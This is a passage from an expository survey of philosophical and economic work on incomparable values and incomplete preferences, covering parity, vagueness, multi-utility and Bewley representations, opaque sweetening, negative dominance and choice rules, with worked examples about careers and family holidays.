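This explanation fits Leah less well. She notices $1,000, and playing the clarinet is easy to tell apart from drafting contracts. Thresholds of discrimination explain why similar things seem equally good, whereas the small-improvement argument is most convincing for things that are obviously different. If Leah instead can't detect small differences in how good the careers are overall, then there is a ranking that she fails to detect, and the explanation is again her ignorance.

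Thresholds are also a doubtful model of rational preference. The drinker can taste the difference between 0 and 16 grains but not between 8 and 16, so she could work out that the cup with 0 contains less sugar than the cup with 8. And differences too small to notice can add up. Warren Quinn described a man with an implanted device that has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, which hardly increases his pain and earns him $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, yet he may reach settings so painful that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0.

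### Incomparability

Raz takes judgments like Leah's at face value and concludes that the two careers are incomparable, since neither is better and they are not equally good. He also thinks that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz doesn't infer that companionship is worth more than money, because that would imply that anyone who took the money was acting against reason. He holds that a person must regard the two as incomparable to be capable of companionship. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions someone takes part in. Raz's argument also has little to do with Leah, who can weigh a salary against work she loves without betraying anybody.

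We often compare very different things without difficulty, so the differences between the careers are not enough to make them incomparable. Chang invents a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, although Mozart composed music and Talentlessi carves stone.

### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang uses this comparison to argue that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only ways in which two things can compare.

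1. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative.
2. Imagine a long line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi. Each differs from the one before by being slightly worse in a single respect.
3. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi.
4. When two things are very different but comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them impossible to compare.
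5. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, and with the one above him, and so on up to Michelangelo.

If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but none of the three familiar relations holds between them, there must be a fourth, which Chang calls parity. She calls two things incomparable only if no positive relation holds between them, whereas on the definition used so far, two artists on a par would also count as incomparable. Although the dispute can look verbal, Chang thinks it matters because she holds that reason can justify a choice between two options only if they are comparable.

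Chang acknowledges that step 4 has exceptions. Suppose that one policy gives you a welfare of 10 and me 9, while another gives you 9 and me 10. If nobody can weigh your welfare against mine, the policies can't be compared. But if the second policy gave you 10 instead of 9, it would be better than the first, because it would be as good for you and better for me. This small change would make the policies comparable. Chang therefore restricts step 4 to comparisons in which we balance one respect against another. It isn't clear that her own example qualifies. If Mozart surpasses Talentlessi in every respect that bears on creativity, we can rank them without balancing anything, so step 3 is no evidence that we could balance Mozart's strengths against Michelangelo's.

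Step 4 also resembles the premise of the ancient sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so by repetition a single grain must be a heap. Chang replies that "heap" and "bald" are vague because they apply in degrees, while things are either comparable or not. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this defence fails and that the chaining argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Step 4 could fail even if "comparable" has a sharp boundary, because one small change along the line of sculptors could cross it.

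### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

If Herbert has lost some of his hair, it may be neither true nor false that he is bald. John Broome thinks cases like Leah's are similar. There are several acceptable ways to make "better career" precise, some of which give more weight to pay and others to enjoyment. Law comes out better than music on some of them and worse on others. On each, law is better, worse or equally good, so it is true that one of these relations holds, but there is no fact about which.

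Vagueness is a familiar feature of language, so this explanation doesn't require a new relation of value. It also fits Leah's judgments. Premises 1 and 3 would be neither true nor false, and she could easily mistake their not being false for their being true. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, concludes that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Chang later agreed that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness.

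Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He relies on a "collapsing principle", which for "better" runs as follows: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then it is true that X is better than Y. The idea is that if we can rule out only Y's being better, X must have the advantage. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, sets out Broome's argument for populations with and without an extra person. It runs the same way for careers:

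1. Suppose that law at $80,000 and music are definitely incomparable. Then music is definitely not better than law at $80,000.
2. There is no exact salary at which law becomes better than music. So at some higher salary, say $120,000, it is neither true nor false that law is better.
3. Law at $120,000 is definitely better than law at $80,000. If music were better than law at $120,000, it would also be better than law at $80,000, which contradicts step 1. So it is false that music is better than law at $120,000.
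4. By the collapsing principle, it is true that law at $120,000 is better than music. This contradicts step 2.

We must therefore give up definite incomparability, the blurred boundary or the principle. Broome gives up definite incomparability. Rabinowicz points out that it could still be indeterminate whether two careers are incomparable.

Erik Carlson objected to the principle with an example about two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equally good in every respect except that Alf has rhetorical skills that Beth lacks. It is indeterminate whether such skills make someone a better philosopher, but they certainly don't make anyone worse. So it is false that Beth is better, but not false that Alf is better. The principle then implies that Alf is definitely better, even though his only advantage may not count. Broome doubts that it can be indeterminate whether a feature counts, but his doubt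 is hard to accept, since nobody has an exact list of what makes a good philosopher.

Without the collapsing principle, vagueness could still explain Leah's case, but that explanation would no longer rule out incomparability. Chang's main objection to it is that people may settle borderline cases arbitrarily, but not hard comparisons. Suppose Jack and Jill must each classify Herbert, a borderline case, as bald or not bald, and the result has no consequences. They may as well flip a coin, and if they classify him differently, they don't really disagree. But if Jack says that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill denies it, they do disagree and can give reasons. One possible reply is that people can always argue over how to apply words like "creative", even in borderline cases. Chang answers that existing theories of vagueness let people settle borderline cases by stipulation,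 so her opponents need a new theory. That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't show that no such theory is possible.

### Value as what one may prefer

Rabinowicz's model allows for both vagueness and incomparability. It defines value relations by the preferences a person must or may have. X is better than Y if one must prefer X. The two are equally good if one must be indifferent between them. They are on a par if one may prefer X and may also prefer Y, though not both at once.

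Suppose that exactly three preference orders over the careers are permissible:

| Order | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First | L+ ≻ L ≻ M |
| Second | M ≻ L+ ≻ L |
| Third | L+ ≻ L ~ M |

L+ is above L in every order, so L+ is better than L. L and L+ are each above M in the first order and below it in the second, so each is on a par with M. The model thus reproduces the pattern of the small-improvement argument. Parity no longer looks mysterious, because it means that opposite preferences between two options are both rationally permissible.

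Someone comparing two options can prefer either one, be indifferent, or have a gap, meaning neither a preference nor indifference. At least one of these four attitudes must be permissible, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations of permissible attitudes. Parity covers the four combinations in which both preferences are permissible, with or without indifference and a gap. If only a gap is permissible, the options cannot be compared at all. Rabinowicz suggests that this might be true in *Sophie's Choice*, where a mother has to decide which of her two children will live, and it seems wrong for her to prefer one or to be indifferent.

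Rabinowicz adds vagueness by letting it be unclear which orders are permissible. Suppose one may prefer law at $120,000 to music, but it is unclear whether one may instead have the opposite preference or be indifferent. If one may, the two are on a par, and if not, law is better. Either way music isn't better, but it is unclear whether law is. Nothing seems wrong with this situation, yet the collapsing principle forbids it.

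Rabinowicz admits that his model has a drawback. It seems true by definition that "better than" is transitive, but in the model this follows only because every permissible order has to be transitive, which may not be true by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Johan Gustafsson also objects that if Chang's argument establishes a new value relation, a parallel argument about preferences should establish a new attitude. Rabinowicz's model has no place for one, so its defenders have to describe Leah's attitude as a gap.

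### Incomparable values without a gap, and a gap without incomparable values

On Rabinowicz's account, facts about the careers don't determine what Leah prefers. Her friend Omar can choose between the same two careers, and he prefers law. He knows that law is not better than music, but his preference is still permissible. The careers are incomparable, yet there is no gap in Omar's preferences. This requires that preferring law be different from judging it better, and Rabinowicz treats a preference as a disposition to choose.

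Suppose Leah has to choose between two phone contracts that offer the same service. The first costs $20 a month, and the second costs $15 a month plus a yearly fee of $72. The first is better because it costs $240 a year rather than $252. But Leah hasn't done the sum, finds both leaflets confusing and has no preference. Her preferences have a gap, although the contracts are easy to compare.

Her gap between the contracts can close in only one way, because her wants and the information in the leaflets already determine the answer. Her gap between the careers may be different. She might come to prefer music after a summer with an orchestra, or law after a summer in a law firm, and nothing in her present attitudes favours either result. Other gaps may never close. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who can't say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza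 or the extinction of the giant panda, because she has no common scale for comparing the two losses.

If Leah eventually comes to prefer music, it doesn't follow that she preferred it all along. She may have discovered a preference or formed one. It would help to know whether equally careful reflection on different experiences would have led her to the same answer.

A gap can also exist only in an observer's model of a person's preferences. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, distinguish methods that treat gaps as part of someone's preferences from methods that leave gaps where information is missing. Careers that Leah scores for pay, security and enjoyment can illustrate both kinds of method.

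Suppose a woman scores careers on pay, security and enjoyment. She weakly prefers one career to another when it does at least as well on at least two of the three scores and isn't behind by 2 or more on any. Law scores (1, 1, 0) and music scores (0, 0, 2). Music isn't weakly preferred to law because it does at least as well only on enjoyment. Law does better on pay and security, but it isn't weakly preferred to music because it is 2 behind on enjoyment. So she weakly prefers neither career to the other, even though we know her rule and all her scores.

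Now suppose we don't know Leah's rule, only that she prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0) and that a score two careers share makes no difference to how she ranks them. We can infer that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), because only the shared first score has changed. But we can't infer how she ranks (1, 1, 1) against (0, 2, 2). A model that includes only the preferences we can infer leaves that pair unranked, though Leah may have a firm preference.

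### Incomplete and indeterminate preferences

Preferences themselves might be vague. If Leah's preferences are incomplete, it is false that she weakly prefers law to music and false that she weakly prefers music to law. If they are vague, each of these claims may be neither true nor false. She could still satisfy completeness, provided that at least one of the claims is true on every acceptable way of making her preferences precise.

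The standard argument that rational preferences are transitive uses a money pump, a sequence of trades that leaves an agent with something she strictly disprefers to what she could have kept. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) argues that this argument fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate.

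An example with three options shows why completeness matters. Suppose that someone weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but doesn't weakly prefer X to Z. Her preferences are not transitive. If they are complete, she must strictly prefer Z to X, so they form a cycle, X ≽ Y ≽ Z ≻ X, which a trader can try to exploit. If gaps are allowed, she may have a gap between X and Z, and then there is no cycle. Indeterminacy doesn't avoid the cycle in the same way, because if it is false that she weakly prefers X to Z, completeness implies that she strictly prefers Z to X.

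This is a problem for anyone who uses the small-improvement argument against completeness. Step 4 relies on transitivity, but the money-pump argument for transitivity depends on the assumption that rational preferences have no gaps. So the critic of completeness needs another reason to accept step 4. Donald Davidson argued that transitivity is part of what "preferred to" means, just as it is part of what "longer than" means. That seems too strong, since we understand what people prefer even when their answers about holiday packages violate transitivity.

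However, step 4 needs only one part of transitivity, the principle that if Leah strictly prefers L+ to L and is indifferent between L and M, then she strictly prefers L+ to M. The coffee drinker violates this principle because she can't taste small differences, but Leah has no such limitation. If she really regarded L and M as interchangeable, she would have no reason to prefer L+ to one but not the other.

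## Incomplete preferences as sets of utility functions

Leah has no preference between law and music, and still has none if law pays an extra $1,000 a year. No single utility function can represent this pattern, but a set of utility functions can. Maria, the parent who ranks holidays only where her two children agree, illustrates this. Her daughter Eva loves the mountains, and her son Leo loves the beach. The table gives each child's utility for five holidays. A games room at the hotel adds 1 to each child's utility.

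| Holiday | Eva | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| A: mountains | 4 | 1 |
| A+: mountains, with games room | 5 | 2 |
| B: beach | 1 | 4 |
| B+: beach, with games room | 2 | 5 |
| C: lake | 2 | 2 |

Maria weakly prefers one holiday to another exactly when it scores at least as high for both children. So she strictly prefers A+ to A, and B+ to B. She has a gap between A and B, and adding the games room to A doesn't remove it, because Leo still likes the plain beach better than A+ (4 against 2). She also has a gap between the lake and either plain holiday. But she strictly prefers A+ to the lake, since A+ is better for Eva and no worse for Leo.

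Only complete orders have utility functions, so Maria's has none. Giving equal numbers to any two options between which she has no strict preference doesn't work, because then u(A) = u(B) and u(B) = u(A+), so u(A) = u(A+). But she strictly prefers A+ to A, which requires u(A+) > u(A).

### A function that works in one direction

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, dropped completeness, which he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He kept a single function and asked less of it:

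- if X ≻ Y, then u(X) > u(Y);
- if X ~ Y, then u(X) = u(Y).

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) call such a function an "Aumann utility". Adding the two children's scores gives one for Maria: 5 for A, 7 for A+, 5 for B, 7 for B+ and 4 for C. Whenever she strictly prefers one holiday to another, the one she prefers has the higher total.

We can't infer her preferences from the numbers, though. A and B tie at 5, although she has a preferential gap between them and isn't indifferent. A+ gets a higher number than B, although she has a preferential gap between those two as well. If we count Leo's score three times, the new function satisfies both conditions just as well, but it gives A+ 11 and B 13, which reverses their order.

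Aumann's theory covers lotteries, and his functions are expected utilities. Two years later, in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as Eva's and Leo's do, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

A one-way function is still useful for finding an acceptable option, meaning one to which Maria strictly prefers nothing else on the menu. Any option that maximizes the function on a menu is acceptable. Gorno and Monteiro (2026), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, show that if a reflexive and transitive relation has a one-way function, then for each menu it has one that is maximized by all the acceptable options and no others. For example, Maria could take either option from the menu {A+,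 B}, and counting Leo's score twice gives both of them 9. But the right function depends on the menu. A function that also worked for {A, B} would have to give A, B and A+ the same number, whereas a one-way function must give A+ a higher number than A.

### Many functions together

A multi-utility representation keeps all the information in a preference relation. It is a set of utility functions such that X ≽ Y exactly when every function in the set ranks X at least as high as Y. Eva's and Leo's functions form such a set for Maria. The relation has a gap when two functions rank a pair in opposite orders, and it has indifference when every function gives both options the same number.

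Ok (2002) studied representations of this kind in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, writing the numbers as a vector, such as (4, 1). If we don't require the functions to be continuous or few, a short proof shows that such a representation exists exactly when the relation is transitive and reflexive (every option is weakly preferred to itself).

1. For each option Z, define a function that gives 1 to every option weakly preferred to Z and 0 to all the others.
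2. Suppose X ≽ Y. If the function for Z gives Y a 1, then Y ≽ Z, so X ≽ Z by transitivity, and X gets a 1 too. So every function ranks X at least as high as Y.
3. Suppose instead that X is not weakly preferred to Y. The function for Y gives Y a 1, by reflexivity, and X a 0. So at least one function ranks X below Y.

For Maria, the function for A assigns 1 to A and A+ only, and the function for B assigns 1 to B and B+ only. The two functions rank A and B in opposite orders, as the representation requires.

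Because the proof assumes so little, we can't infer much about Maria's psychology from the existence of a representation. The proof's five functions represent the same preferences as the children's two, and she needn't have any of them in mind. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, also found the requirements "surprisingly weak" when the functions must be continuous, but not when the set must be finite. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, avoids choosing arbitrarily among sets by taking all the functions that never contradict a weak preference. With Maria's five holidays, these are the functions that rank A+ at least as high as A and C, and B+ at least as high as B and C.

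A function in the set need not be a one-way representation by itself. Leo's function gives A+ and the lake the same number, although Maria strictly prefers A+ to the lake. Some preferences have a multi-utility representation but no one-way function at all. The lexicographic order over the plane is an example. It has a multi-utility representation because it is reflexive and transitive. Debreu's argument that there are too few rational numbers uses only strict preferences, so it rules out a one-way function too.

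A rival approach keeps one utility function and adds a measure of vagueness. In Manzini and Mariotti's *How vague can one be* (2004), an agent strictly prefers X to Y when u(X) exceeds u(Y) by more than a threshold. If the threshold can differ for every pair, this fits Maria, but only by setting a high threshold wherever she has a gap. Under extra axioms, including one that an agent has a gap exactly when she would rather postpone the choice, the threshold depends only on Y. Maria doesn't fit this version. She prefers A+ to A but not B+ to A, so u(A+) must exceed u(B+). She also prefers B+ to B but not A+ to B, so u(B+) must exceed u(A+).

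### Expected utility without completeness

The functions of 0s and 1s aren't much help with lotteries, where we want to calculate expected utilities. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved the result that most later work uses. The prizes can form any compact metric space, such as a finite list or all sums of money from $0 to $100. The axioms are these:

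- *Reflexivity and transitivity.*
- *Independence*: X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z, for every lottery Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if X₁ ≽ Y₁, X₂ ≽ Y₂ and so on, and the two sequences of lotteries approach X and Y, then X ≽ Y.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set of continuous utility functions such that X ≽ Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) adds that the set can be closed and convex, meaning that it contains its limits and all averages of its members.

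*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) describes the geometry behind theorems of this type. Given independence, Maria's attitude to two lotteries depends only on the differences between the probabilities they give each prize. We can write these differences as a list of numbers, one for each prize. The lists that count as improvements form a closed convex cone, a region that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. Every such cone is the region that satisfies some set of linear inequalities, and the coefficients in each inequality are a utility function.

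The continuity axiom differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which Maria violates. Suppose staying at home is worth 0 to each child, so she prefers A+ to the lake and the lake to staying at home. Their axiom requires her to prefer some mixture of A+ and staying at home to the lake. But any chance of staying at home brings Leo's expected utility below the 2 he would get at the lake. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren 2012) characterizes the preferences that have a compact set of utility functions, each of which preserves every strict preference. Leo's function couldn't belong to such a set, because it gives A+ and the lake the same utility although Maria strictly prefers A+.

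Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. Two sets do so exactly when they generate the same functions through three operations: adding members with non-negative weights, adding constants, and taking limits. For instance, we could include the sum of Eva's and Leo's functions, because it ranks one option at least as high as another whenever both of their functions do. We could also multiply all of Leo's numbers by ten. But we can't replace Eva's function with the sum, because the mountains would then score (5, 1) and the beach (5, 4), and Maria would strictly prefer the beach.

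*Revealed Convex Preference* suggests reading the functions, for an agent without children, as plausible candidates for her own utility function. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes an agent who "reserves a judgment" when two of her functions conflict. Both readings fit Leah, who might be unsure how much weight to give money. The theorem concerns only the structure of her preferences, so neither reading follows from it.

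### Unknown probabilities

Gaps in preferences can also come from beliefs. Suppose Maria is now going on holiday alone and has a single utility function, but doesn't know what the weather will be. The mountains are worth 4 to her in a cool summer and 1 in a hot one, the beach is worth 1 in a cool summer and 4 in a hot one, and the lake is worth 2 either way. The table's two columns then stand for cool and hot weather instead of Eva and Leo.

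In Truman Bewley's 1986 model, an agent has a set of probability distributions, called priors. She weakly prefers prospect f to prospect g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior in the set (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025, *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*). Transitivity, independence and continuity still hold, as does completeness for prospects that don't depend on the unknown facts. Bewley separately assumes that when the priors disagree, the agent stays with what she has.

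Suppose Maria puts the chance of a cool summer somewhere between 30% and 70%. At 30%, A+ is worth 2.9 and B is worth 3.1. At 70%, A+ is worth 4.1 and B is worth 1.9, so she has a gap between them. If a forecast narrows the range to between 40% and 60%, A+ is worth at least 3.2 and B at most 2.8, so she prefers A+. She also comes to prefer the plain mountains to the lake, because the mountains are now worth at least 2.2. Her gap between the plain mountains and the plain beach remains. Information can therefore close some gaps without changing what she wants.

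When both probabilities and utilities are uncertain, the natural representation is a set of pairs, each with one prior and one utility function. Nau explains that such a set is usually not convex, which makes it harder to handle. Suppose that under one pair a cool summer has a 20% chance and a prize is worth 0.2, while under another a cool summer has an 80% chance and the prize is worth 0.8. The prize's contribution to expected utility from a cool summer is 0.04 under the first pair and 0.64 under the second, or 0.34 on average. Since the average chance of a cool summer is 50%, the prize is worth 0.68 in a cool summer under the averaged function. The same calculation gives 0.32 for a hot summer. The prize's value now depends on the weather, so the average is no longer a pair of one prior and one utility function. Nau needs a stronger axiom to represent preferences by such pairs alone.

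### Giving up transitivity too

In 2011, Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper changed Bewley's rule to require only one prior instead of every prior. Their agent weakly prefers f to g if at least one prior gives f an expected utility at least as high as g's. This makes preferences complete but not transitive. With priors from 30% to 70%, Maria would weakly prefer A to B because of the 70% prior, and B to A+ because of the 30% prior. But she wouldn't weakly prefer A to A+, because A+ is better whatever the weather.

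Nakamura and Yanagita study a family of preferences that includes both rules. The agent has several sets of priors, and weakly prefers f to g if every prior in at least one set favours f. Such an agent can violate both completeness and transitivity. Nakamura and Yanagita then partly restore either condition, using two tests. The first is whether every prior in some set favours f, and the second is whether every set contains a prior that favours f. Completeness corresponds to accepting f if it passes either test. A weak form of transitivity, which applies only when the first and last prospects in a chain don't depend on the unknown facts, corresponds to requiring f to pass both.

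*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data in which incompleteness and intransitivity appear together. It also claims that no existing model drops both completeness and transitivity while keeping independence. That claim is too strong, because Nakamura and Yanagita's family of models does this.

Gorno and Monteiro drop both conditions for one-way functions. If the options can be listed in a sequence, a one-way function exists if and only if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. This helps when an analyst has recorded that someone weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has recorded nothing about X and Z. The no-cycle condition excludes Rubinstein's man who can't tell close numbers apart, because a chain of indifferences connects numbers that he strictly ranks.

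### A bonus in a closed box

Hare's *Take the sugar* uses gaps like Maria's to construct the puzzle of opaque sweetening. Suppose a travel agent has two closed boxes, one containing a voucher for the mountains and the other a voucher for the beach. A fair coin toss determined which voucher went in which box. The agent then adds a games-room upgrade to the left box, and Maria, again choosing for her children, may take one box.

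| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A+ | B |
| Tails | B+ | A |

Each child's expected utility is 3.5 from the left box and 2.5 from the right. So if Maria compares lotteries by the children's expected utilities, she strictly prefers the left box. Yet whether the coin landed heads or tails, she has a preferential gap between the contents of the two boxes.

Hare's main reason for taking the bonus is that the left box offers better prizes with the same chances. It gives an even chance of A+ or B+, while the right box gives an even chance of A or B. Which prize goes with heads doesn't seem to matter. The general principle is called stochastic dominance. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) say roughly that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible prize, it gives at least as high a chance of something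 at least as preferred as that prize, and for some prize it gives a higher chance.

That definition is too permissive when preferences are incomplete. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, reports a counterexample from Jeffrey Sanford Russell that can be adapted to Maria. Suppose one gamble gives her both holidays with a 70% chance and nothing otherwise. Another gives her equal chances of both holidays, only the mountains, and only the beach. The first gamble has a 70% chance of something at least as good as the mountains, compared with 67% for the second, and the chances are the same for the beach. The first gamble therefore passes the test, although it might leave her with nothing and the second can't. The repaired definition pairs portions of the two gambles that have equal probability. In every pair, the first gamble's prize must be at least as preferred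 as the second's, and in at least one pair it must be strictly preferred. The left box also passes this stricter test, since A+ can be paired with A and B+ with B.

Miriam Schoenfield, and separately Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, argued in 2014 that Maria may take either box. Francis and Gustafsson discuss two arguments for this view. One is that if Maria looked inside the boxes, she wouldn't prefer the left one, however the coin had landed. She knows this already, so she may adopt the attitude she would have with full information. The other is that gambles matter only for the prizes they lead to, and she is certain that the left box doesn't contain a prize she prefers to the one in the right box.

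Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't always adopt our better-informed attitudes. Suppose one ticket gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. Maria knows that she won't be indifferent once she sees how the coin lands, but she should be indifferent now. So anyone making the argument has to explain why a lack of preference, in particular, carries over from our informed attitudes to our uninformed ones.

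They also think that concern for the final prizes favours the bonus. If Maria takes the left box and the coin lands heads, Eva gains 4 and Leo loses 2. If it lands tails, Eva loses 2 and Leo gains 4. Each child's possible gain is larger than their equally likely loss. Someone who just records "no preference" for both results ignores the considerations that produce the gap.

Suppose Maria gets 100 such offers, each with its own coin, and the children's scores add up. Always taking the left box is better for Eva than always taking the right one if at least 34 coins land heads, and better for Leo if at most 66 do. The chance that it is better for both is about 99.9%. A defender of Schoenfield's view can answer that Maria faces only one offer, and that a result that is nearly certain over 100 offers isn't certain in one.

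Francis and Gustafsson's direct argument doesn't need utilities. Let N be a prize that is worse than A and B in every respect, such as no holiday. An even gamble with A on heads and N on tails seems exactly as good as the reverse, and no gap is involved in comparing A with N. The same holds for B and N. Now take three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
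| G₁ | A | B | N |
| G₂ | N | B | A |
| G₃ | B | N | A |
| G₄ | B | A | N |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping N with A or B, so Maria should be indifferent between neighbours. By transitivity, she is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. These two gambles give the same prize in state 3, so we can ignore that state by what Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. This leaves an even gamble between A and B, and the same gamble with the prizes swapped. So Maria should be indifferent between the two boxes before the upgrade. The upgrade improves the left box however the coin landed, so she should prefer that box.

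According to the argument, Maria may take either box only if she rejects transitivity or the sure-thing principle, or cares which side of the coin brings a holiday and which brings nothing. The sure-thing principle is the most open to doubt, because it is closely related to independence, which has a surprising consequence for agents with incomplete preferences.

### Independence against negative dominance

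A coin flip between the mountains and the beach is worth 2.5 to each child and the lake is worth 2, so on the expected multi-utility model Maria strictly prefers the flip to the lake. But she doesn't prefer either the mountains or the beach to the lake. If she gives up the lake for the flip, she will therefore end up with a holiday she doesn't prefer to the one she gave up.

Lederman's axiom of negative dominance forbids this. Under this axiom, an agent who strictly prefers one lottery to another must also strictly prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies it. The axiom doesn't forbid taking the bonus, because the left box may contain A+, the right box may contain A, and Maria prefers A+ to A.

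Lederman shows that, given independence, the conflict arises even without calculating averages for both children at once. It is enough to assume that when a lottery affects only one child's score, Maria values it at the average. His proof is as follows, with Eva's score written first.

1. An even lottery over holidays that score (0, 2) and (4, 2) affects only Eva, so Maria is indifferent between it and the lake, (2, 2). The same is true of an even lottery over (2, 0) and (2, 4), which affects only Leo.
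2. By independence, she is indifferent between the lake and a lottery that gives each of these four holidays a 25% chance.
3. Improve (0, 2) to (0, 4), and (2, 0) to (4, 0). Each change helps one child and doesn't hurt the other. By independence, she strictly prefers the new lottery to the lake.
4. The new lottery contains (0, 4) and (2, 4), which average (1, 4), the beach. It also contains (4, 2) and (4, 0), which average (4, 1), the mountains. By independence, she is indifferent between it and a coin flip between the beach and the mountains.
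5. So she strictly prefers that coin flip to the lake, which violates negative dominance.

The assumption about averages describes an agent who is neutral about risk to a single child, and such neutrality does not seem irrational. Lederman also proves versions of the result that allow the agent to be averse to such risks.

Francis and Gustafsson would give up negative dominance. They compare a job that offers $160,000 and 35 days of holiday with a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin flip averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and time off in proportion to their amounts has good reason to prefer the certain package, even if she doesn't prefer it to either package in the coin flip. In their view, negative dominance gives too much importance to overall rankings of prizes and too little to the features that make people want them. This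 explains well why the preference is reasonable, but it is still odd that Maria knows she will end up with nothing she prefers.

Lederman explores giving up independence instead. In his theory, an agent values a lottery at its average only when she can rank all of its prizes against each other, and she still obeys stochastic dominance. Maria would then take the bonus but have no preference between the lake and the coin flip. The drawback appears in step 2, where she is indifferent between the lake and each of two lotteries, one that affects only Eva and one that affects only Leo, but not between the lake and a coin flip between those lotteries. Lederman admits that this failure of independence needs a new justification, because the usual explanations appeal to risk aversion.

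Using many more utility functions can preserve both principles. One of the added functions gives 1 to any holiday that scores at least 2 for each child and 0 to all others. It gives the lake 1 and the coin flip between the mountains and the beach 0, so Maria no longer prefers the coin flip. Lederman shows that a set containing every function of this kind satisfies both independence and negative dominance. But Maria would then hardly ever prefer a risky option to a safe one. For example, she would have a gap between the lake and a gamble with a 99% chance of a holiday that scores 5 for both children and a 1% chance of staying at home.

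## Choosing with incomplete preferences, and detecting them

Maria has a preferential gap between the mountains and the beach, but the school holidays are coming and she has to book something. If her preferences were complete and transitive, she could choose whatever ranked highest. Because her preferences are incomplete, she needs a rule for choosing from menus where no option ranks at least as high as all the others.

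### Three choice rules

Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, compares three rules:

- *Optimality*: the agent may choose an option if she weakly prefers it to everything on the menu.
- *Maximality*: she may choose an option if she doesn't strictly prefer anything else on the menu to it.
- *Strong maximality*: she rejects every option that fails maximality. She then rejects any option that she ranks level with a rejected one, and repeats this until there is nothing more to reject. She may choose anything that is left.

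When Maria chooses between the mountains and the beach, optimality permits neither, because she doesn't weakly prefer either to the other. Bradley objects that a preference gap between two options should normally make both permissible. Maximality and strong maximality both permit either holiday, and they always agree when preferences are transitive, as Maria's are.

To separate them, Bradley uses a teacher who knows her students' marks only as ranges.

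| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

One student beats another in a subject if the first student's whole range is above the second's. Ann beats Bob in maths and their English ranges overlap, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Carol beats Bob in maths and Bob beats Carol in English, so the teacher ranks them equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Suppose the teacher has to nominate one of the three for a prize.

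| Rule | Whom she may nominate | On a finite set, every menu has a permissible choice exactly when preferences are |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Nobody | Complete and acyclic |
| Maximality | Ann or Carol | Acyclic |
| Strong maximality | Ann | Suzumura consistent |

Optimality rules out Ann because the teacher doesn't rank her at least as high as Carol. Maximality rules out only Bob. Bradley thinks this is too permissive, because someone who is indifferent between Bob and Carol shouldn't accept one and reject the other. Strong maximality rules out both Bob and Carol. The drawback is that choices from pairs no longer determine choices from larger menus. The teacher may nominate Carol when the only other candidate is Ann or Bob, but not when both are available.

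### Suzumura consistency

The condition in the last row of the table comes from a 1976 paper by the economist Kotaro Suzumura. It forbids any chain of weak preferences that contains a strict preference and leads back to its start. Gorno and Monteiro use the same condition for their one-way functions.

Bradley thinks Suzumura consistency should replace transitivity for agents whose preferences may have gaps. Suppose a teacher ranks Ann above Bob and Bob level with Carol. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann at least as high as Carol. If rationality doesn't require her to compare every pair, Bradley sees no reason for it to require her to compare this one. Suzumura consistency only forbids her from ranking Carol at least as high as Ann.

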